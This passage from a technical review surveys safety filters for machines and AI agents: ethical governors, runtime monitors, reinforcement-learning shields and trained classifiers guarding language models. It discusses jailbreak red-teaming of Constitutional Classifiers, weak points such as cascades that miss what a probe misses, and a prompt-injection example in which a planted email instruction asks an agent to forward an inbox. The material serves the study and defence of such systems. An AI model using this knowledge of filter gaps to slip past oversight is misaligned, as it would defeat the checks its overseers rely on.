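The proof also shows that the engine would send the robot into the hole to spare a person a minor bump, even though the fall scores 10 and the bump only 4. A designer might not want this, but it follows from the ranking, which first keeps the actions that are best for people and considers the robot only to break ties. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge that their language cannot express an exception for cases where the robot has much more to lose. It also cannot take account of context, so it treats a given outcome as equally bad in all circumstances.

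### A risk score for a robot arm

Both designs depend on people to write down what counts as harm. Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut (2026), in *A Real-Time Neuro-Symbolic Ethical Governor for Safe Decision Control*, leave part of that work to a learned component. They trained DistilBERT, a small language model, on written descriptions of everyday actions that carried the label acceptable or unacceptable. The model reads a description of the robot arm's next task and estimates the probability $p$ that the task is unsafe. The governor then calculates a risk score:

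$$R = 0.6\,p + 0.2\,\bigl(1-\max(p,\,1-p)\bigr) + 0.2\,\mathrm{Var}(p,\,1-p).$$

If $R$ is below a fixed threshold, the arm carries out the task. Otherwise it moves to a safe position.

The second term is largest when the model is undecided, and the third measures how far apart the two probabilities are. With only two labels, both terms can be calculated from $p$, and $R$ rises whenever $p$ rises. Comparing $R$ with a threshold therefore gives the same verdicts as comparing $p$ with a suitably adjusted threshold, although the two terms appear to allow for doubt. The published algorithm's only explicit rule is the comparison of $R$ with its threshold. It has no prohibitions or obligations like Arkin's, so its symbolic part is more limited than the name suggests.

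The model classified about 73% of 2,782 test descriptions correctly. It passed 419 of the 1,285 unacceptable ones, about a third, and wrongly flagged 324 of the 1,497 acceptable ones. It therefore missed unsafe cases more often than it raised false alarms, which is hard to reconcile with Aueawatthanaphisut and Aueawatthanaphisut's description of the governor as a conservative safety filter. During training, the model's errors on the training examples almost disappeared while its loss on other examples roughly tripled, a sign that it was memorising.

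The robot trials used simulated tasks rather than a physical arm, and descriptions that mentioned possible physical harm consistently produced high scores. But the governor's only input is the description. "Move the knife to the tray" is the same input whether the kitchen is empty or a child is reaching for the tray, and the design relies on other safety systems to detect the child.

### When the description or the prediction is wrong

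Arkin's governor needs a correct label for everything its rules mention, but it has to predict very little apart from the effects of its weapons. The consequence engine doesn't need labels such as "cultural landmark", but it requires everyone's location and a prediction of what they are likely to do next, and someone must still specify which outcomes are bad.

Prediction also takes time, and a robot attempting a rescue has little of it. The first consequence engine evaluated every possible move. Dennis and Fisher report that a later version, which Vanderelst and Winfield built for humanoid Nao robots, tested only a limited selection. The robot's ordinary controller supplied that selection and so determined part of the ethical choice, because the engine could not pick a rescue outside it. A later governor that Arkin's group built for health care has longer to reason than a robot that must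 stop someone from falling. It monitors a patient with Parkinson's disease and a caregiver, and intervenes when, for example, they start to shout at each other.

The designs also fail differently, as the table shows.

| Filter | It misses a real danger | It sees a danger that isn't there |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical governor | The robot attacks, if an obligation applies | The robot holds its fire |
| Consequence engine | The robot drives on to its destination | The robot leaves its course and may collide with someone who was safe |
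| Risk score for the arm | The arm carries out the task | The arm moves to its safe position |

The effect of a missing fact on the governor depends on which fact it is. If no sensor or map shows the hospital, the governor does not apply the prohibition on attacking hospitals. If nothing identifies the vehicles as an enemy convoy, it does not apply the obligation to attack convoys, and the robot does nothing. Requiring a positive reason to fire therefore protects against some gaps in the description, but not against the omission of a hospital.

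A false alarm from the consequence engine is more serious than one from the governor, because the engine responds to danger by acting, which is also how it can help. In the tower, such an engine could compare sending a lift to floor 80 with leaving it idle at floor 34, and predict the caller's fifteen-minute wait. But its forecast would depend on calls that nobody had made yet, and a wrong forecast could send the lift away just as a crowd left the conference.

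Some harms are hard to simulate. Dennis and Fisher give the examples of harm to privacy within a family and to a person's freedom to decide for themselves. A robot that helps someone at home might predict quite accurately what smoking will do to its owner's lungs. Dennis and Fisher suggest that the robot should check that the owner knows the risks and then let them smoke, a conclusion it could not reach by forecasting the owner's health.

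One proposal combines several sources of evidence. One component might simulate collisions and another might assess privacy, and each would send its results to an "arbiter" that applies the rules. Engineers could then verify the arbiter separately, much as Dennis and colleagues verified the consequence engine, and test each source of evidence by whatever method suits it.

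## Which rules a filter can enforce

Even a filter that describes every situation correctly and never mispredicts cannot enforce every rule. A filter that can only stop a lift, for example, cannot enforce the tower's ten-minute limit. Computer scientists developed the theory of enforceable rules for security software, which watches a program and steps in before the program breaks a policy. The theory applies to any machine that can act only through a filter.

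### Executions, safety and liveness

An *execution* is the sequence of actions a machine takes in one run, such as "close the door, go up, stop, open the door". An execution may end or go on for ever. Under many rules, whether an execution is permitted depends only on that execution.

A rule is a *safety property* if every execution that breaks it does so at a definite moment and nothing afterwards can undo the violation. "The lift never moves with its door open" is a safety property, because closing the door later does not change the fact that the lift moved with it open. A rule is a *liveness property* if any execution that has run for a finite time can still be continued in a way that satisfies the rule. "Every caller eventually gets a lift" is a liveness property. Even if a caller has waited an hour, a lift could still come, so nobody can ever tell from the wait so far that the rule has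 been broken.

Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005), in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, state both definitions formally. Write $P(\sigma)$ when execution $\sigma$ satisfies the rule, and $\sigma' \preceq \sigma$ when $\sigma'$ is an opening part of $\sigma$. Then

$$\text{safety: for every } \sigma,\quad \neg P(\sigma) \;\Rightarrow\; \exists \text{ finite } \sigma' \preceq \sigma \;\; \forall \tau \succeq \sigma' :\; \neg P(\tau)$$

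$$\text{liveness: for every finite } \sigma,\quad \exists \tau \succeq \sigma :\; P(\tau)$$

The first line requires every forbidden execution to have a finite opening part after which every continuation $\tau$ breaks the rule. The second requires every finite opening part to have some continuation that satisfies the rule.

"Safety" is a technical term here, so "The lift never plays music before noon" is a safety property even though breaking it endangers nobody. A deadline can turn a liveness property into a safety property. For example, "Every caller gets a lift within ten minutes" fails at a definite moment, when somebody's wait passes ten minutes.

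### What a filter can do by stopping the machine

In *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), Schneider considered a monitor that watches a machine step by step and halts it just before it breaks a rule. He proved that such a monitor can enforce only safety properties.

The monitor observes only the current execution, so the rule must be one that a single execution can satisfy or break by itself. Because the monitor cannot observe future actions and the machine might stop at any moment, the monitor cannot allow a forbidden sequence on the assumption that later actions will make up for it. Any rejection must also come after a finite number of steps. A rule that meets these conditions is a safety property.

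In one of Schneider's examples, a monitor must make sure that a customer who pays for a service gets it. The monitor can block everything the seller's program tries to do after the payment except deliver the service, but the program can simply stop without delivering it. So the monitor can enforce the safety property "after payment, do nothing except deliver", but not "after payment, deliver", which isn't a safety property.

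The result does not hold in reverse, because there are safety properties that no halting monitor can enforce. Schneider's example is a limit on how many seconds a user may have to wait for a resource, which is the same as the owner's rule in the tower. Halting a lift does not stop the caller's wait from getting longer, because the monitor has no control over time. If the rule counted the machine's steps instead of seconds, halting would enforce it, since a halted lift takes no more steps. But the lifts could then comply with the rule without moving at all.

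Schneider's theorem has two useful consequences for people who write a filter's rules. A monitor that enforces a strict rule also enforces every looser rule that follows from it, though it blocks some behaviour that the looser rule allows. Several monitors in a row enforce all their rules together. Lumbreras's committee could therefore add a module for each new rule without rewriting the old ones, though a machine whose actions must pass many modules may be able to do little.

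### Holding actions back and adding new ones

Schneider thought it made no material difference whether a monitor halts the machine or replaces the forbidden action with an acceptable one. Ligatti and colleagues found that the choice can make a difference if the monitor can also hold actions back and release them later. They call such a monitor an *edit automaton*.

Suppose a rule says that a program that takes any action must eventually carry out an audit. This is a liveness property, because a program that has not yet done the audit can always do it later. A halting monitor cannot enforce this rule. If it allows the program's first action, the program may never do the audit, and if it halts the program, it may have stopped one that would have done so. An edit automaton can hold the action back while letting the program continue as though the action had succeeded. It does the same with every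 later action until the audit comes, then releases them all in order. If the audit never comes, no action has taken effect outside the filter, so the rule still holds.

Ligatti and colleagues proved that this method works for any rule that permits an endless execution exactly when it permits infinitely many of that execution's finite opening parts. (They also require that a computer can decide whether a finite execution is permitted, and that doing nothing is permitted.) The monitor can release the actions it has held back each time they complete a permitted opening part. Every safety property meets this condition, and so do some liveness properties.

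A rule that a program must eventually close every file it opens does not meet the condition. The program might open file 1, open file 2, close file 1, open file 3, close file 2, and so on forever. This execution is permitted because every file gets closed, but after the first step at least one file is always open, so the monitor can never safely release the actions. The same problem arises in a busy tower, where somebody is always waiting for a lift.

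Holding actions back also requires that nobody outside the program needs to see them yet. In an example from Ligatti and colleagues, a program sends an email and its next steps depend on the reply. The monitor cannot hold the message back while the program continues, and it cannot recall the message once sent. A robot's movements are even harder to hold back. The method suits databases much better than lifts, because database software already collects the parts of a transaction and commits them together.

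Adding actions is more useful for physical machines. A filter in the tower could send a lift itself once a caller has waited nine minutes. That would enforce the ten-minute limit if a free lift can always reach the caller within a minute, which the filter would have to ensure beforehand.

### Inaction, small steps, intention and fairness

The inaction clause of Asimov's First Law is a safety property in the technical sense, since each harm a robot allows happens at a particular moment. A filter that can only stop the robot cannot enforce the clause, because stopping the robot produces the inaction that the law forbids. The filter must be able to add an action, and it must evaluate doing nothing as one option among others, as Winfield's consequence engine does.

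Even then, a filter cannot always enforce the clause as Asimov worded it, because the robot may have no action that would prevent the harm, as sometimes happened in Dennis and colleagues' grid world. To make the rule enforceable, a designer has to limit which people the robot must watch over and add a condition, such as applying the rule only when the robot has a safe path to the person.

Some actions are harmless separately but harmful together. A program may be allowed to read a private file and to send messages, but sending a message after reading the file can leak its contents. A filter that looks at one action at a time would approve both. Schneider enforces the rule "no sending after reading a file" with a monitor that has two states and so needs only one bit of memory. The monitor starts in a state that allows everything. When the program reads a file, the monitor switches permanently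 to the second state, which blocks every attempt to send. Basin (2012) gives access rules that depend on a program's past actions as a standard example of rules that a monitor can enforce.

The two-state monitor is much cruder than the rule people have in mind. For example, it stops a program from sending a birthday greeting after reading a recipe. Its designers must also identify every way of sending a message, and Schneider warns that some of these may lie deep inside the system. If one program reads a file and passes the contents to another that sends them, two separate monitors may allow both steps unless they share their memory or treat the handover as sending. A filter can also block a harmful combination of actions only if someone has thought of that combination. Even if it recorded every preparation made by the killer robot that Génova and colleagues describe, it would still need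 a rule specifying which series of preparations amounts to murder.

Rules about intention are harder to enforce, because the same actions can serve different intentions. Suppose a robot receptionist asks a guest when he will be out of his room. It may want to schedule the cleaning, or it may have learned that searching the room gives it information that helps it please him. If the filter's record contains only actions, the record is identical in both cases until the search begins, so until then the filter must treat both cases the same way.

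Schneider's theory allows an execution to include the machine's internal states as well as its actions. If a robot's plan had a state called "finding out when the room is empty in order to search it", a monitor could block the question whenever the robot was in that state. Gordon's rovers have plans that can be read this way. A neural network has no states labelled like this, so someone would first have to find out the reasons behind its actions. Without that, a filter can enforce only a rule about conduct, such as a ban on entering occupied rooms without permission.

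Filters can enforce some fairness rules exactly but not others. Whether a customer's race affects an insurer's price depends partly on what the same customer would have paid had their race been different, but the execution contains only the price the insurer actually charged. Schneider makes the same point about secrecy, where whether one value reveals another depends on the values both take in other possible executions. A monitor that sees only one execution cannot enforce such a rule exactly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as charging everybody the same price, but this also forbids charging more for a house that floods every winter.

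Other fairness rules concern totals. *Demographic parity* requires a decision-maker to give favourable decisions to the same proportion of each group. A year's decisions can violate this rule if the whole series counts as one execution, though no single decision can. *Fairness Shields* (2024) describes a filter that checks each decision as it is made and changes as few decisions as possible while ensuring that the totals are fair at the end of a fixed period. One of its examples is a team that has to be linguistically balanced.

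Suppose a firm fills ten posts one at a time and needs at least four French speakers and four German speakers, where each recruit speaks only one of these languages. If the first six recruits speak French, the filter must block a seventh French speaker, because hiring one would leave only three posts for German speakers. The filter must do this even though nobody has yet broken the rule, which applies to the final team.

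A thesis on the same method, *Towards Responsible AI* (2025), argues that guaranteeing fairness over fixed periods fits the way regulators assess it better than guaranteeing it in the long run. But to count the groups, the filter must know which group each person belongs to. An insurer would have to give the filter the information about race that it keeps from the pricing program. The filter may also reach the right totals by rejecting the seventh French speaker, who might have been the best applicant that day. Most fairness methods adjust a decision-maker once, before deployment. Enforcing fairness during use is newer, and *Energy Shields for Fairness* (2026) lists only one earlier work that does it.

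### Why the last step can be too late

Suppose a car is travelling towards a cliff at 20 metres per second, and its brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. It needs $20^2 / (2 \times 5) = 40$ metres to stop. A filter that blocks only the action of driving over the edge would still let the car maintain its speed when it is 30 metres from the cliff. By the time the filter blocked an action, it would have no acceptable action to substitute.

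A shield avoids this by working out in advance the states from which the machine can still keep to the rule. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) treats the problem as a game between the machine and its surroundings. In each round, the machine observes a move by its surroundings and then chooses an action. The machine wins if it never breaks the rule, however long the game lasts. A program can solve such a game by elimination.

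1. It marks as lost every state in which the machine has already broken the rule.
2. It marks as lost every state in which the surroundings have some move after which each of the machine's actions leads to a lost state.
3. It repeats the second step until it finds no more lost states.

The remaining states make up the *winning region*. The shield permits only actions that keep the game inside this region, so the next round always has at least one permitted action. All this calculation happens before the machine starts work, and afterwards the shield only looks up which actions are permitted.

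### The water tank

Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A valve controls the inflow, which is between 1 and 2 litres a second when the valve is open and zero when it is closed. People draw off between 0 and 1 litre a second. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also stay in each new position for at least three seconds.

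A learning program operates the valve to save energy. It starts without information about how the heater's consumption depends on the water level, so it has to learn this by trial and error.

Suppose the level is 95 litres and the program wants to open the valve. Opening it breaks no rule at that moment. But if the water comes in at full speed and nobody draws any off, the level reaches 97 litres after one second and 99 after two. The filter must then either close the valve too early or let the tank overflow in the third second. To avoid this, the shield has to calculate the worst case before it allows the valve to move. If $L$ is the current level in whole litres, the conditions are

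$$\text{to open the valve:}\quad L + 3 \times 2 < 100, \;\text{ so } L \le 93$$

$$\text{to close the valve:}\quad L - 3 \times 1 > 0, \;\text{ so } L \ge 4$$

The shield therefore does not let the valve open above 93 litres or close below 4. The same reasoning, applied one second at a time, shows when the shield must move the valve itself. The table assumes that the valve has already been in its position for three seconds.

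| Valve | Shield keeps it as it is | Program decides | Shield moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 94–99 litres | 2–93 litres | 1 litre |
| Open | 1–3 litres | 4–97 litres | 98–99 litres |

The program can choose freely at most tank levels. The full game has 602 states, which combine the modelled state of the tank with the valve's recent history. One state represents all rule violations, and another represents any tank behaviour that the model excludes. Alshiekh and colleagues' software computed the shield in less than a second.

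### Two guarantees and a model

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields guarantee *correctness* and *minimal interference*. Correctness means that the machine never breaks the rule and the shield always leaves it a permitted action. Minimal interference means that the shield blocks an action only if, in some surroundings that fit the model and everything observed so far, taking that action could lead to a violation whatever the machine did afterwards.

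Neither proof depends on how the learning program works, so both hold whether the program is a table of numbers or a large neural network, and however long it keeps learning. The proofs therefore establish the independence from the learning program that Lumbreras wanted from a filter.

Both guarantees depend on the model of the surroundings. The model must allow for everything the real surroundings can do, but it can leave out whatever does not matter for the rule, as the tank's model leaves out energy. If the water pressure rises and the valve lets in 3 litres a second, opening it at 93 litres can bring the level to 102, and the real tank overflows. In the game, the machine wins automatically if the surroundings do something the model excludes, because the shield only has to work where the model is right.

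A designer can guard against this by assuming a wider range of inflows. If the model allows for an inflow of up to 4 litres a second, the shield keeps the valve shut above 87 litres instead of 93. The tank is then safe at higher pressures, but on ordinary days the shield blocks actions that would have done no harm. Interference is "minimal" only for the given model, so a very cautious model can produce a shield that interferes a great deal.

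Alshiekh and colleagues accept that the need for a model is the method's main drawback, but they argue that it is unavoidable, because nobody can say which actions are safe in a given state without some idea of their consequences. The shield must also know which state it is in. In one experiment, a program learned to play the computer game Seaquest, in which a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The program saw only pictures of the screen. The shield took the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the game's simulator, whereas a shield for a real submarine would have to rely on gauges.

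If the model of the tower allows any number of people to call at once, some pattern of calls will be too much for all sixteen lifts, and the program will mark the starting state as lost. The owner would learn before the conference that no filter can enforce the ten-minute limit without some cap on the traffic. With a cap, the limit might be achievable, but sixteen real lifts with dozens of floors and a waiting time for every caller have far too many joint states for the simple elimination described above.

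### How a shield affects learning

Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, note that reinforcement learning alone does not guarantee safety during training or in use. A shield can be used in both periods. It can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or let the learner choose and then replace an unsafe choice.

The shield's interference mostly sped up learning in Alshiekh and colleagues' experiments. With the water tank, programs with and without a shield all found the best way to run the valve, but the shielded ones found it considerably sooner. A simulated car learning to drive around a block improved faster with a shield and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of the experiment. In Seaquest, the shield prevented violations but made no difference to the score.

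This is partly because a shielded learner spends no time on disasters. It can also learn more from each step. When the shield replaces an action, the learner can adjust its estimates of both the action it proposed and the replacement. If it submitted a ranked list of actions, it can adjust several estimates at once.

How the shield was set up, however, affected how well the learner did. In one experiment, a robot had to visit two places in a small grid while avoiding another robot that circled the middle. Only the learner that submitted three ranked choices and received no penalty for blocked ones found the shortest path. Learners that submitted a single choice, or were penalized whenever the shield blocked them, ended up with longer paths.

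When the learner chooses an unsafe action, something else must choose a safe replacement. Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) write in *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning* that shields commonly pick a safe action at random or use a fixed fallback, regardless of the effect on the task. Their shield simulates a few safe steps ahead and favours the actions that look best for the learner's goal. In grid worlds, even a short look ahead could be enough to find the best path, and the safety guarantee still held.

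How a learner behaves without the shield depends on what it learned from blocked actions. Suppose the tank's program repeatedly tries to open the valve at 95 litres. The shield keeps the valve closed, the tank uses little energy, and the program receives a high reward. If the program credits this reward to the action it chose, it learns to keep trying to open the valve at 95 litres. This is harmless while the shield is in place, but the tank may overflow if somebody removes the shield.

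The designer can instead penalise the program for each blocked request. The program then learns to avoid many unsafe actions without ever carrying one out. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the trained program may still attempt some unsafe actions, and they conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in either case. Without its shield, such a program might break the rule more often than one that trained without a shield and learned from its own accidents. People who train a machine behind a shield should therefore treat the two as a single system and test what happens if the shield fails.

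### When nobody has a complete model

A robot on a slippery floor beside a cliff may slide in the wrong direction when it takes a step, so there may be no way to rule out a fall. For each action, a *probabilistic* shield calculates the probability that the robot would ever fall if it took that action and then behaved as safely as possible. The shield blocks the action if this probability is above a threshold that people have chosen.

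*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests such shields in two small simulated worlds, one with a slippery path beside lava and one with an opponent that tries to catch the agent. The shield in the second world is designed for the worst the opponent could do, so the agent can learn its task without also having to learn by trial and error how to escape. The software generates the model from the program that runs the world, so the user never has to read it. This is convenient for simulations, but real environments have no such program.

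Several recent methods therefore learn part of the model from experience. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt and Galesloot, 2026) assumes that people know which results each action can have but not how likely they are. The shield estimates the probabilities while the agent explores. It may block many actions at first, and it allows more as the estimates improve.

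A cautious shield can become less restrictive as the robot gathers more data. Suppose the robot may take a certain step only if it slips at most 5% of the time, and it has slipped in 2 of 100 trials. The true rate could plausibly be as high as 7%, so the shield blocks the step. After 20 slips in 1,000 trials, the observed rate is still 2%, but the plausible maximum has fallen to about 3%, so the shield can permit the step.

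Each of those thousand trials carries some risk of a slip. Brorholt and Galesloot name balancing exploration and safety as one of the challenges of their approach, along with deciding when to recompute the shield. Running trials in a harmless place can help, provided the floor there is as slippery as it is beside the cliff.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with a range of possible probabilities and requires safety for the worst values in that range. It proves that the resulting shield permits exactly the behaviors that are safe under those values. When the range comes from samples, the guarantee holds only with high confidence, because an unlucky sample can produce a range that misses the true value. The agent's rewards recovered as the number of samples grew. These statistical guarantees also assume that the probabilities stay the same, so a shield learned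 from the tower's traffic in ordinary weeks would have no guarantee for the week of the conference.

For machines that move continuously, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (2026) describes a shield that uses a Gaussian process to learn how the machine responds to its controls. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that predicts a value and a margin of uncertainty, which is usually wide where the model has few examples. Engineers also prepare a simple backup controller, which may be a plain linear formula, and the shield hands control to it when necessary. They can then verify the backup instead of the learned program. This is close to the original appeal of filtering, though the proof now also depends on whether the margins are right.

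*ProSh* (2025) goes furthest by doing without a model of the surroundings. It judges how risky the options are with a learned estimate, the "backup critic", and its formal guarantee depends only on the critic's accuracy. The theory mainly covers surroundings in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. The critic is also likely to be least accurate early in training, when the agent knows least about what is dangerous. *ProSh* leaves it to future work to develop a safety margin that adjusts to this.

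## Filters that are themselves learned

The shield for the water tank had to check only two actions, opening a valve and closing it. An AI agent built on a language model acts by writing messages, running programs and using websites. Nobody can list everything such an agent might do, and nobody has a model of its surroundings from which to compute a shield.

Even a rule against deleting important files is hard to write. A programmer can block the usual delete command, but most deletions are harmless, and a program can also destroy a file by overwriting it. In *AgentSpec*, Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025) had a language model write such rules from a few examples, and some of the rules recognised only the files and folders mentioned in the examples. Rules about text are even harder to write, because the same paragraph of chemistry can be homework for one reader and part of a weapon for another,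 and no list of forbidden words can separate the two cases.

Engineers therefore often train a model to do the filtering. A trained filter can respond to cases that nobody listed, but its behaviour comes from training, as does that of the machine it guards. Freezing its weights keeps it from changing but doesn't make its response to an untested text predictable. Lumbreras's argument relied on a component that people can check because it does not learn, whereas they can usually only measure how often a trained filter goes wrong.

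### When violations are rare

A filter can let a forbidden action pass (a *miss*) or stop a permitted one (a *false alarm*). Suppose an agent takes a million actions, 100 of them forbidden, and the filter misses 5% of the forbidden actions and raises a false alarm on 1% of the permitted ones.

| | Filter blocks | Filter permits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 forbidden actions | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 permitted actions | 9,999 | 989,901 |

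The filter blocks 10,094 actions and is right about 95 of them, or 0.94%. In general, if $q$ is the share of actions that are forbidden, $m$ the rate of misses and $f$ the rate of false alarms, then

$$\text{share of blocks that are right} = \frac{q(1-m)}{q(1-m) + (1-q)f}.$$

Catching more violations barely changes this. Even if the filter caught every violation, about 99% of its blocks would still be wrong, because permitted actions outnumber forbidden ones by almost 10,000 to one. The false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,500 for half of the blocks to be right.

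Suppose someone has to review every block, at two minutes each. The review takes about 336 hours, more than eight working weeks, and the reviewer finds only one real violation in every 106 blocks. A reviewer who released everything unread would be right 99% of the time but would release all 95 violations.

Something similar happens when people have to approve an agent's actions one at a time. Anthropic's programming assistant, Claude Code, used to ask users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of these requests. A careful reader might approve nearly as many, since most of the commands are probably safe, but people who almost never see a dangerous request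 have little reason to keep reading. Anthropic now uses a trained filter, called auto mode, by default on several plans, and reports that it did at least as well as manual review on every measure the company tested.

### Screening questions and answers

Anthropic also uses trained filters on its Claude language models to stop them from helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair of filters, one for the user's input and one for the model's output. A "constitution" lists the permitted and restricted kinds of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, for instance, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry but not of how to purify restricted chemicals.

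The filters learn these rules from examples, which the researchers produce as follows.

1. A language model that has had no training in refusing harmful requests writes questions for all the categories in the constitution, and then harmful and harmless answers.
2. Another model removes any refusals that got in by accident.
3. The researchers translate and rephrase the examples automatically, to cover more of the ways people might put things.
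4. A model writes further examples that imitate known *jailbreaks*, which are attempts to get round a language model's safeguards.
5. The researchers add ordinary harmless material from outside contractors and train the filters on the whole collection.

After every token (a word or part of a word), the output filter gives a new score estimating whether the full answer will be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the answer stops there. Users can therefore read an answer as Claude writes it, without waiting for a check of the whole text.

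The filters don't use the constitution while they are running. People can read it to learn what the filters are supposed to do, but they must test the filters to find out what they actually do. Lumbreras's committee could add a rule to its module that would apply at once, but a new rule in the constitution takes effect only after the researchers generate more examples and retrain the filters. The retrained filters may also make different mistakes in applying the old rules.

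Sharma and colleagues found that listing permitted content was essential for limiting false alarms. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) goes further by naming legitimate settings, such as journalism and victim support, in its constitution and by including in the training data harmless requests that resemble harmful ones in topic and vocabulary but differ in intent.

*Exstill* (2026) reports that the filters of 2025 reduced the success rate of 10,000 synthetic jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Claude refused an additional 0.38% of real requests, and computing costs rose by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues had also invited 405 people to attack a stricter prototype. In more than 3,000 hours, none of them found a single method that drew detailed answers to all ten test questions. One participant seemed to have found one, but the filter had correctly flagged the answer, and a fault in the surrounding software had released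 up to 128 more tokens after the flag.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with a filter that scores each answer together with its question, because some answers look harmless on their own. This filter used 50% more compute than the pair. To reduce that, they tried a *cascade*, in which a filter that needs little compute screens everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. In their final system, the first filter is a *linear probe*, which computes a weighted sum of numbers that Claude calculates anyway while it writes. When the probe's score is high, a separate model also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two scores.

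| System | Computing cost (pair = 100) | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Pair of filters for input and output | 100 | 0.073% |
| One filter for the whole exchange | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of a smaller and a larger model | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Cascade of a probe and a model | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The probe forwards about 5.5% of exchanges. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* estimates that the whole system adds roughly 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4.0, and reports an 87% drop in refusals.

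That 87% is the drop in the refusal rate from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. When Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the older design with recalibrated thresholds, it refused only 0.073% of requests, so the new design lowered the rate by about a third. Two of the intermediate systems they tested refused fewer requests than the final one. Still, 0.05% is very low. Even if all those refusals were mistakes, a filter with this false-alarm rate would block only about 500 permitted actions in the imagined million, and about one in six of its blocks would be correct.

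The evidence on misses is weaker. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts on the final system, compared with five in 569,000 attempts on the cascade before it. The earlier rate would give about 1.7 weaknesses in 198,000 attempts, so finding only one could easily be luck. The attempts are also not a random sample of future attacks, because attackers learn from their failures.

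As *Exstill* points out, cascades also have a drawback. The stronger filter receives only what the probe flags, so nothing later in the cascade can catch what the probe misses. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the method to a 2001 system for recognising objects in pictures. That system's first layer used little computation and threw out most of the candidates, and any object it rejected was lost.

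*Exstill* reports that OpenAI sometimes runs its slower safety model in parallel with the answer so that users don't have to wait. The user may then read the text before the safety model has judged it, in which case the model is a detector rather than a filter.

### Written policies for an agent's tools

An agent affects the outside world through *tool calls*. A tool call names a program, such as one that sends email, and supplies its arguments, such as an address and a message. Ordinary code can check a tool call much more easily than free text.

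In AgentSpec, a rule language that Wang and colleagues designed, each rule has a trigger, a check and a response. For example, before any bank transfer, the system checks whether the recipient is a family member, and if not, it asks the user. Other responses are to stop the agent, carry out a different action, or have the language model reconsider. The check can be any programmable condition. To keep a household robot from pouring water over a laptop, Wang and colleagues listed the objects that are allowed to get wet, and the robot stops if it is about to pour onto anything else.

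With hand-written rules, a simulated robot carried out none of the dangerous household tasks and completed 54% of the safe ones, down from 59% without the rules. Wang and colleagues report that the rules also caught over 90% of the dangerous programs in a test with risky programming instructions. They inspected the 333 programs the rules had flagged and released 58 as harmless. About one in six flagged programs was a false alarm, even though every instruction in the test asked for something risky. The share of false alarms would be much larger among ordinary instructions.

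Checking a rule took one to three milliseconds, while the programming agent needed about 25 seconds for a task. Coded rules are faster than nearly every trained filter.

The rules that a language model wrote were less reliable. They stopped 87% of the risky programs and about 96% of the risky household tasks. But one rule, meant to prevent harmful spills, banned all pouring, so the robot could no longer water a plant. Another did not forbid putting a kettle full of wine on the stove. Wang and colleagues use "precision" and "recall" inconsistently for the household results, so it is unclear how many safe tasks these rules blocked.

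*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a model write a new policy for each task. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. The first policy permits only a search for that email. The list includes summarising the user's recent emails and posting the summary on Slack, a chat service, so the agent needs permission to read those emails and to post on Slack. Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy can then narrow to allow posts to that name only. If one of the emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to a stranger, the code blocks the call because no rule permits sending email.

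A model that has just read the planted instruction might of course propose a policy that allows it. Progent therefore compares each new policy $P'$ with the current policy $P$. Write $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that $P$ permits. A solver, which is a program that settles questions of logic, checks whether

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P).$$

A new policy that permits nothing new takes effect automatically. Somebody has to approve any other policy. This proves that the agent's permissions can never grow without approval, whatever the model writes. It doesn't prove that the initial policy was right or that the person who approves an expansion will be careful.

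Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking and travel tasks with planted instructions. The instructions succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On another test set, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests the system approved every expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user, so these figures reflect the quality of the model's policies, not what the solver's guarantee adds. When a person reviewed the initial policy and each expansion on AgentDojo, the rate fell to zero. Only 6% of the updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have much less to read than if every action needed approval.

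*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that people make mistakes when they write such policies by hand, and that automatic policies depend on a language model to ignore malicious instructions. The solver partly answers the second objection, if someone reads the expansions. Shi and colleagues also acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an agent from being persuaded to buy an inferior product from a shop it is allowed to use, because the purchase is a permitted call, and that Progent does not check what the agent tells its user.

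### A second model as the judge

Many policies don't mention tools or arguments. For example, a company handbook may forbid employees to post "misleading" content, and someone has to decide whether a particular post is misleading. *ShieldAgent* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) assigns that decision to a second agent.

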